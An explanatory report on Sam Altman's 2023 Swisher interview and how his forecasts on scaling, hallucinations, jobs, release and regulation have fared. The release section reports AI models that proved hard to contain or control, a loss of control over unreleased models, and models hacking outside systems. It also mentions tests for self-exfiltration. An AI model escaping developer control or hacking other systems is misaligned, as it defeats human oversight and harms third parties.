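# Sam Altman's forecasts in his March 2023 interview with Kara Swisher

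## The March 2023 interview and what Altman predicted

On 21 March 2023 the journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, for her podcast "On with Kara Swisher". OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, a week earlier. In a little over forty minutes, Altman discussed how fast such models would improve, how companies should release them, who should regulate them, and why a nonprofit controlled a business in which Microsoft had invested heavily. Some of his statements were predictions, but many were promises or advice, which are easy to mistake for forecasts in hindsight.

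### The people and the occasion

Swisher had covered Silicon Valley since the dot-com years, for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times among others. She first met Altman when he was running Loopt, a location-based social app that failed. He went on to lead Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies, and helped start OpenAI in 2015 while he was there. He was 37 at the time of the interview. The two were on good terms, and a year later Altman interviewed Swisher for City Arts' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024).

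Altman and Swisher met in San Francisco on Tuesday 21 March 2023. Swisher said on the recording that Google's chatbot Bard had launched that day, and *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) announced sign-ups in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Vox Media released the episode, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4 & the A.I. Arms Race* (2023), on Thursday 23 March. Prakash (2023), writing the day after the release in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*, mistakenly dated the interview itself to that Thursday. The difference matters because the public had had access to Bard for only hours when Altman told Swisher that he was not watching any rival especially closely.

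### GPT-4, scaling and AGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the same day Guzman (2023) published *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it answers a question by predicting one word after another. On its launch page, *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. The company also admitted that GPT-4 still "hallucinated". A model hallucinates when it presents a falsehood as fact, for example by citing a paper that does not exist. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, treats reporting test results alongside weaknesses as a precedent for later releases.

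Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power and more data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's loss, roughly how badly it predicts text, falls along a regular curve as training grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A C^{-\alpha}$$

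Here *C* is the amount of computing power (or data, or model size), *L*∞ is the floor that the loss does not go below, *A* is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. In language models α is small. If it were 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor. Each gain therefore takes a large increase in computing power, but the gains are regular, and this regularity impressed Altman. He told Swisher that by the time of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, he could look at the scaling laws and see how far the method might go.

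By 2023 OpenAI was using such curves for planning. It predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code by extrapolating from models that had used 10,000 times less computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) claimed accurate prediction of capabilities as well as loss, though OpenAI conceded on the launch page that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Altman's confidence in the interview rested on a curve for loss, but most of his forecasts were about what people would be able to do with the models, which no equation predicts.

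AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad ability at roughly the human level or above. Asked to explain the term, Altman said offhandedly that people mean AI above some threshold "where it's really good". OpenAI's published definitions were stricter. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay Altman wrote for OpenAI the month before the interview, defined it as AI generally smarter than humans. AI could reach one of these thresholds years before another. A system might be smarter than most people at most things but still do very little of the economy's work because it can't do physical tasks, isn't allowed to do the work, or isn't reliable enough.

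Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI either. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families and finds none of them adequate as a working test on its own. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes giving an AI the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people and scoring it from 0 to 100%, where 100% represents the range and skill of a well-educated adult. This measure is usable and has been applied to GPT-4 and GPT-5. But it appeared two and a half years after the interview, and nothing Altman said to Swisher commits him to it.

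### Two records of one conversation

There are two records of the interview, and neither will do alone. One is an edited text, New York magazine's *Sam Altman on What Makes Him ‘Super Nervous’ About AI* (2023), which carries a note that editors had cut it for length and clarity. The other is a machine transcript of Vox Media's recording, with a timestamp every few seconds and a great many mistakes. (The version in the print magazine, New York magazine's *On With Kara Swisher* (2023), opens with a question that comes almost forty minutes into the recording, so it is no guide to the order of the talk.)

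One remark shows why both the magazine text and the recording are needed. Swisher asked why GPT-4 seemed more impressive at first glance than it really was. In the magazine, Altman answers that someone used to call GPT-4 the "world's greatest demo creator", meaning that it was good for demos, where mistakes do little harm, but poor where a business needs reliability. In the recording, at 15:59, the remark is about GPT-3, and Altman goes on to say that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. The recording is almost certainly right, because GPT-4 had been public for only a week, too short a time for "used to", and the contrast only makes sense with an older model. The magazine's version makes Altman seem to criticize the product he had come to talk about.

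In other places the transcript is less reliable than the magazine version. At 28:54 it has Altman saying that OpenAI "can't" make a nonprofit work if someone gives it tens of billions of dollars. The magazine has "can", which is clearly what he meant. At 47:01 it garbles his caveat that progress could hit a wall at any time, so anyone relying on the transcript would miss one of his few explicit doubts about his own expectations. At 12:49 the software transcribed "ChatGPT" as "John Altman".

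The magazine also dropped Swisher's opening and closing conversations with her co-host, Nayeema Raza. It printed an exchange about what made Altman proudest that is missing from the podcast, so the producers presumably trimmed the tape too. The magazine is the better source for Altman's wording, and the recording is better for timing and for what the magazine left out. Claims that depend on a single word require both.

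### Forecasts, commitments and recommendations

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, a commitment is a statement of what OpenAI will do, and a recommendation is a statement of what others should do. Only forecasts can be judged for accuracy. If OpenAI drops a commitment, that is evidence about how far to trust its promises, or about how its circumstances changed, but it is little evidence about Altman's foresight. If a government ignores his advice, he has failed to persuade it, but that doesn't mean he was wrong about the future.

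The table lists twelve statements in the order Altman made them. "Open-weight" models, which he called "open source", are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Time | What Altman said | Kind | Date or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | AI will bring an economic transition | Forecast | None; he thought it already visible |
| 14:43 | OpenAI will keep to gradual public release, so that people and institutions can adapt and find faults | Commitment | None |
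| 17:17 | Hallucinations, already rarer with each model, will go on declining | Forecast (implied) | OpenAI's weekly internal count; no figure or target |
| 18:12 | A big new algorithmic idea will help to ground models in truth | Forecast | "At some point" |
| 19:34 | After one year, progress may look as unremarkable as a new iPhone | Forecast | March 2024; no measure |
| 19:43 | After ten years, people will be "pretty impressed" | Forecast | March 2033; no measure |
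| 23:55 | Returns to investors and employees have a ceiling, and the nonprofit gets everything above it | Commitment | A cap, but no number |
| 35:08 | OpenAI will try to fund itself by subscriptions instead of advertising | Commitment (hedged) | None |
| 38:24 | Many very good open-weight models are coming, and nothing can stop them | Forecast | "In the coming years" |
| 46:30 | Governments should see inside companies that train the most capable models, with auditors in the buildings | Recommendation | "Immediately"; capability threshold left open |
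| 48:00 | A global body should regulate the makers of potential AGI, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Recommendation | None |
| 49:14 | A new law should settle liability; whoever last modifies a model should bear it | Recommendation | None |

A statement's grammar does not reliably show which of these labels fits it. On liability, Altman used the future tense, saying that "we will need a new law", but he was telling legislators what to do. He also said that the ceiling on returns would remain far below what a technology company might earn. This belongs with the commitments, although it sounds like a prediction, because OpenAI controlled the ceiling. The commitment on advertising was weak from the start, since Altman said OpenAI had "made the bet" not to rely on advertising but immediately added that he was not opposed to it.

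Two of Altman's larger claims are deliberately left out of the table. He still believed, as he had written in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but this ranks the danger above others without giving its likelihood. Near the end, asked about his greatest hope, he spoke of healthier lives and material abundance for later generations. He plainly believed it, but a hope so far in the future can't be checked in 2026.

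### What he left out

Altman gave no date for AGI. The closest he came was saying that systems like OpenAI's could become AGI "at some point" and describing what the profit cap was for "in the world where we do succeed". Both remarks allow for failure, and they fit the charter, where OpenAI called the timeline uncertain. He later gave a date, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*.

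On jobs, Altman predicted only that there would be an economic transition, and he did not estimate how many AI would destroy. The hosts raised the threat to jobs. At 4:42, before Altman appears, Raza asked whether the fear that "our jobs are at risk" was overblown, and Swisher said it was, comparing AI to the car and electric light. After Altman left, the hosts discussed reports of workers in Africa earning less than two dollars an hour to train the machines that would replace them. The magazine cut both conversations. In the interview itself, Swisher mentioned in passing that the technology industry was shedding jobs, as part of a question about an arms race, and Altman answered the part about the race. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* he had listed job displacement among the questions society would face, again without a number. He later gave a figure for tasks rather than lost jobs. Fortune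 (2025) quoted him as saying that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks in the not very distant future.

### Judging loose forecasts

None of the six forecasts in the table can be scored by the standards of forecasting research, because Altman stated no probabilities. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) set two conditions for scoring a forecast: the event must be defined well enough for people to agree whether it happened, and the forecaster must state a probability. They add that most real forecasts do not meet these conditions. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* is similarly discouraging about predictions ten years out or more, because past forecasters were usually too imprecise to judge and seldom said how confident they were.

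Altman was answering questions in conversation, so scoring his forecasts as a percentage would be false precision. Some other forecasters write predictions that are meant to be graded. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with predictions for the following year, and its record up to the 2026 edition is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted.

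The alternative is to judge in words and include a category for statements that can't be judged. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* graded the futurist Ray Kurzweil on a five-point scale from true to false, with "Cannot decide" in the middle. Dan Luu, who graded a group of futurists, declined to score one because his predictions were too vague, and found another's mostly too far in the future to judge. These problems are worth keeping separate, because waiting makes it possible to judge the distant predictions but doesn't help with the vague ones.

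Each of Altman's forecasts gets one of four verdicts. A forecast held if events by December 2026 match the ordinary sense of his words, and it failed if they contradict it. It is still open if its date has not arrived, so the ten-year forecast stays open until March 2033, even if progress already looks impressive. It is too vague to test if no one can describe a result that would have proved him wrong.

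The last verdict needs some care because Altman set no deadline. He expected a new algorithmic idea "at some point", so the forecast could not have been proved wrong even if none had appeared by 2026. Counting his correct forecasts would therefore make his record look better than it is, especially if the count ignored how hard each forecast was to make. That difficulty is usually hard to judge, because Open Philanthropy found that most old forecasts have no baseline to compare them with. The hallucination forecast has at least a rough one. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy, so in March 2023 Altman was predicting that a trend would continue.

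## Model progress, AGI and jobs

### The iPhone comparison

When Swisher asked what would come next, Altman said that AI, like technology as a whole, was on a very long exponential curve, and that people misjudge such curves because they keep adjusting their expectations. He said people might have been impressed if told in 2018 that GPT-4 would exist in 2023, but probably not if told four months before the interview, just after trying ChatGPT. He expected the same in future. After a year the models might seem only a little better, as each new iPhone does, but after ten years people would be "pretty impressed".

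The arithmetic is simple. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows in *t* months by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

If the doubling time *d* is seven months, the quantity grows by a factor of about 3.3 in one year and about 145,000 in ten. If *d* is much shorter, even one year's change is hard to miss. The comparison with a phone therefore depends on how fast the quantity grows, which Altman didn't specify.

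The first half of the forecast ran to March 2024, and the models on sale then fitted it. OpenAI's best model was still a version of GPT-4, called GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper and could take in longer documents. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, released Claude 3 Opus that month and reported a score of 86.8% on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, compared with GPT-4's 86.4% a year earlier. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*. He used it for brainstorming and found that it only occasionally helped with longer tasks. His verdict is weaker evidence because he was comparing GPT-4 with the models he hoped to build, not with those of March 2023. The small advance in the models is better evidence, and on that basis the one-year forecast held, though he had hedged it with a "maybe".

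The second half isn't due until March 2033, but one measure already covers about a third of the distance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

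$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human's time and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, and METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reproduces METR's results for two later OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's results for two of Anthropic's Claude models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the latest figure, from METR's November 2026 update.

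| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate GPT-4's five minutes would have grown to a little over five hours by September 2026, but the actual figure is several times that. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, a much bigger improvement than a new phone brings. Even people who work with the measure have underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who is now at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she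 thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

Estimates of long time horizons are imprecise. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. As of January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, warn that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. GPT-4's horizon was near the low end of that range, so its successors' first sixfold gain took little improvement in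 ability, while the further rise from half an hour to a week took substantially more.

A model with a time horizon of a week is not necessarily as useful as an employee for a week. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

Progress since GPT-4 is clearer in mathematics. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics of the cryptography that protects the internet. US security agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The work goes far beyond brainstorming, but outsiders can't yet judge how much of it the models did because the companies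 have not published the findings.

Altman acknowledged that progress might stop. While listing what OpenAI should show government auditors, he said its expectations for future models might be totally wrong because the company could "hit a wall anytime". It had not hit one by December 2026. Even if progress stopped in 2027, that would hardly weaken his ten-year forecast, since people in 2033 could still be impressed by what models could do before the stop.

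### Hallucinations

Altman gave the standard explanation of why GPT-4 made things up. It works by predicting the next word, so it completes a pattern with whatever its training data make most likely. References to research papers follow a very regular pattern of names, year, title and journal, so the model can produce a plausible reference even when no such paper exists.

Altman called the decline in errors from GPT-3 to GPT-4 promising and said OpenAI's internal count was falling every week. He thought more computing power would help, along with users and paid experts who flagged mistakes. He also expected a "big new algorithm kind of idea", perhaps a different architecture, that would make models more likely to stick to the truth and cite sources "during training or inference time" (inference is when someone uses the finished model).

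Reasoning models are the best candidate for that idea. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training rewards correct final answers, and the reasoning uses extra computing power at inference, so the method operates at both of the stages Altman named. But much of the reward comes from problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming, and a model can become very good at those without learning to answer "I don't know" when asked about an unfamiliar minor politician.

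Search with citations, in which the model looks up web pages, answers from them and links to them, is closer to the purpose he described. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already doing this before the interview, and Altman praised Microsoft's work in the same answer. A link also doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence. The forecast has come partly true, because the new method wasn't mainly about truthfulness and search with citations, which was, already existed.

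The decline he described did not continue smoothly from model to model. In April 2025 OpenAI reported how often its reasoning models hallucinated on its PersonQA test, which asks about public figures. The rate was 16% for o1, but among the newer models it was 33% for o3, o1's successor, and 48% for the smaller o4-mini.

By 2026 much of the discussion had moved to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a programmer's blog post on arrowtsx.dev, describes the test's hallucination rate as how often a model gives a false answer instead of admitting ignorance when it can't work out the right one. A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%, although only 30% of its responses are false. A model that knows much less but declines more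 often can have a far lower rate.

In June 2026, according to the same post, the rates ranged from 28% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at 86%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was at 48%, worse than the company's less capable Claude Opus 4.8 at 36%. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported the lowest rate yet among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That result came from a revised version of the test, which may explain some of the drop since June. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's newest model high for factual accuracy, but accuracy counts right answers and doesn't show what the model does when it doesn't know the answer.

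Altman also said that GPT-4 had a long way to go on reliability. Google DeepMind now has a reliability test that scores models on whether they get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score was 92.4%, so even the most consistent model sometimes gets questions wrong that it can usually answer.

Invented citations, the fault Swisher raised, have become a familiar problem in court. Voss cites a public tracker that listed 1,598 US cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One group of lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and received a sanction of more than $110,000. The increase is consistent with a falling error rate, because many more lawyers may be using the tools and more people are looking for the mistakes, but a lower rate per question has not led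 to fewer false citations.

Altman's forecast that hallucinations would go on declining is right about the best models of late 2026 and wrong about several in between.

### How AGI acquired a date

Altman told Swisher that he had become convinced AGI was going to happen, and that by 2018 or 2019 OpenAI had "a real chance" of building it. He gave no date for AGI beyond "at some point". According to New York magazine's text, he also said that in a few years models would do things that were then "totally out of reach", but he didn't name any.

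In March 2024, a year after the Swisher interview, Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*) that he expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade and possibly somewhat sooner. This forecast had a date, but its threshold was even looser than the one he gave Swisher. In September 2024, he wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was possible within "a few thousand days" but might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. The blurb for *How To Build The Future* (2024), a podcast he recorded that autumn, omits this uncertainty and describes him as predicting that superintelligence "is just a few thousand days away".

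In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. He later gave 2030 as the date for AI that surpasses human intelligence. In September 2026 he said in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026) that, with GPT-6 Astra, anyone who wants to have a company already has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". Two months later, models including a newer version of Astra failed Epoch's work trials, which is a good reason to discount that claim. He also promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), and thought they would be sobering for everybody. Sanders reports that in December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension, but would make no confident prediction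 about 2029.

Altman clearly grew more confident, but he may not have been narrowing a single forecast, because what he was forecasting kept changing, from AGI to capable systems to superintelligence to the singularity. Anyone grading him on AGI would first have to choose which of these to count. The later dates are not evidence of what he forecast in March 2023.

### The economic transition

Asked what could go wrong, Altman began with dangers people could already see: computer security exploits, disinformation, and "certainly, there's gonna be economic transition". A moment earlier, he had listed "economic empowerment" among the benefits.

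In two other interviews that month, Altman made forecasts about jobs that were more specific than anything he told Swisher. He told ABC News, in an interview broadcast a week before Swisher's episode, that AI would eliminate a lot of current jobs and that people could make better ones. He worried about the speed of the change, because humanity had adapted well to great technological shifts over a couple of generations, but this one might take less than ten years. On Lex Fridman's podcast, released two days after Swisher's, he said customer service could soon have far fewer jobs, though he wasn't certain of it.

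In August 2026, Altman admitted to the podcaster David Senra that he had expected much more disruption very quickly after GPT-4 (*Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*). Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him as saying he had thought the software business would be "up for grabs right away". He said he had underestimated the economy's inertia: people go on buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that he called the delay a positive in many ways, because it will make the transition smoother, but concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

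Altman used himself as an example of AI changing things more slowly than expected. In Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, he says he still clicks through his email and keeps to-do lists as he has for twenty years, although Codex, OpenAI's agent, could do this for him. Employers have also overestimated the speed of change. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the earlier round, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in the later one, 14% said it had.

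If Altman's memory of 2023 is accurate, his admission shows that he expected more from GPT-4 than he told Swisher. It doesn't make his forecast wrong, since he didn't tell her how fast the changes he predicted would happen.

### The employment evidence

Some kind of transition may now be visible in hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path (31.9 million instead of about 33.4 million). *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes their report. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think that companies are failing to hire people,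 not laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

The extended line is the weak point. It shows how many jobs there would have been if nothing had changed since 2019, but much changed besides AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

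Studies of young workers come closer to measuring AI's effect on jobs by comparing people who are more and less exposed to it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), groups new graduates by major. For those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

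These comparisons account for a recession or rate rise that affects everyone equally, but not for one that falls mainly on the group exposed to AI. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and programming is also among the work that AI does best. Either those cutbacks or AI could explain why a young programmer can't find a job in 2026.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no detectable effect on employment at all. They work for Apollo, an investment firm, and measured exposure by how people in 321 occupations actually use Anthropic's Claude, not by guesses about which tasks AI could do. Their method, difference-in-differences, amounts to fitting an equation of this kind to data from 2015 to 2025:

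$$y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \gamma_t + \beta\,(\text{exposed}_o \times \text{after}_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

Here *y* is employment or wages in occupation *o* in year *t*. The term α accounts for lasting differences between occupations, γ accounts for changes common to all occupations in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β measures the extra change in heavily exposed occupations after AI arrived. It was indistinguishable from zero for employment but negative for wages. Real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the exposed occupations and by 24.3% among service workers.

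β measures the effect of AI only if exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel. The wage result gives some reason to doubt that. The damage was concentrated among the lowest earners, and high earners showed no significant effect. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises during the labor shortages after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could leave the same mark in the data. The employment result has a different limit, because an average over everyone in an occupation can hide a fall in hiring at the bottom. It is therefore compatible with the Stanford finding.

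A cleaner test would compare similar employers that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their business. But companies often adopt it when they are already trying to cut costs.

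## Release practice, regulation and liability

### The argument for gradual release

Altman's answer to economic upheaval, and to the other dangers he listed for Swisher, was to release successive models to the public. He argued that people and institutions can't adapt to a technology they have never seen, and that lawmakers need time to react. Users also find faults and uses that would never occur to OpenAI's "red teamers", the testers who probe a model for weaknesses. He thought a company should make its mistakes early, while models are weak and mistakes do less harm. He also said no one should build AGI "in a secret lab" open only to people privileged and smart enough to understand it, because everyone else deserves a say.

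Altman used "release" to mean giving people access to a model rather than giving the model away. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on its own servers and let customers' software send it questions, so it could fix a fault after release. It couldn't do that once people had downloaded a model's parameters. In 2019 OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. Altman told Swisher that people had ridiculed this caution and that he stood by it.

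The argument that models should be released while mistakes do little harm gets weaker as models improve. When Swisher asked why the stakes were low, Altman stressed the word "relatively", saying they were low compared with where they would be in a few years. On that reasoning, public mistakes will eventually do too much harm to justify what can be learned from them. The argument that release helps people adapt holds for longer, but a company could also help people prepare by publishing what a model can do without letting them use it. Both arguments assume that each release is a small step. If a company withholds several generations of models and then releases the newest, the public has to adjust to all the changes at once.

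Swisher also brought up Tristan Harris, a former Google employee turned industry critic, who had accused OpenAI of starting an arms race. Altman said he was nervous about the "shortcuts" that other companies seemed to want to take, such as rushing out models without all the safety features. He contrasted this with GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished long before March 2023 and held back while people in Silicon Valley urged him to release it. OpenAI later said it had spent more than six months after training on making the model safer.

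### OpenAI's later record

OpenAI spent much less time on safety testing for later models. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed testing of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, into a week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days with o3 before its launch. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation works well for dangers that testers already know how to look for, but they presumably did not know how to look for the ones that took two months to find in GPT-4.

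In the same month OpenAI revised its safety policy to allow looser requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to meet certain conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change. Altman had complained in 2023 about a rival taking shortcuts, and the revised policy made such shortcuts a possible reason for OpenAI to lower its own standards.

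By late 2026 the companies faced the opposite question, whether to release their best models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer thought anyone could release them safely. Mills had more than two dozen sources. Internal tests had shown that the models were hard to contain or control, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

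Holding such a model back is consistent with what Altman told Swisher. He never promised to release every model once it was finished, and his main example of responsible conduct was the months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. A company that released a model it couldn't control would be following a policy of public release but defeating its purpose. OpenAI can also tell people about a model without releasing it. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview Altman gave that December, the company had recently published perplexity figures for its internal models for the first time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a school or a hospital would learn very little from it about what to prepare for.

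The comparison with GPT-4 fails if a company uses the model it is withholding. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 for the public, whereas a model kept inside the company indefinitely to do research for its developers is much closer to the secret lab. Anthropic itself told Axios that a model isn't safe just because customers can't reach it. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Delaying a release is cautious only if the company uses the time to make the model safer and limits the model's use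 in the meantime.

### What Altman asked of governments

Altman wanted the US government to immediately have "much more insight" into companies that train models above a certain level of capability, but he didn't ask it to approve or forbid models. Officials would see what the newest models could do, released or not, and how a company collected its data, audited itself and tested for dangers. They would also see what the company predicted in its internal plans at the start of a big training run. When Swisher mentioned a proposal for a panel of experts, he said he meant "government auditors sitting in our buildings".

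Two months after the interview, on 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a threshold of capability and withdraw the license from companies that broke safety standards. He also proposed tests for specific dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control, and audits by independent experts.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to what Altman had requested in March. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected it, and what their red teamers had found. The threshold measured computing power, which a company knows before training starts, whereas Altman had proposed a threshold of capability, which it can only guess at. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the order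 would have applied only to models trained with about

$$\frac{10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{25}} = 5$$

times as much computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025 and said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies could release powerful models. He asked for one light set of federal rules instead of fifty different sets of state rules. This was a retreat from the licensing he had proposed in 2023. It didn't contradict what he had told Swisher about audits, because an auditor can inspect a model without the power to block its release.

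The US government gained some of its insight into AI models through agreements with companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed similar agreements, according to daily.dev's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release*. But a pre-release test never becomes due if a company keeps the model to itself. In August 2026 the government added a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) traces the framework to a White House meeting with the leading companies. The administration was still keeping it secret in October, when congressional Democrats demanded answers, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret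 AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

### The accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a one-page accord at the White House. OpenAI signed, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Altman was giving a keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went to the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu describes it as self-regulation.

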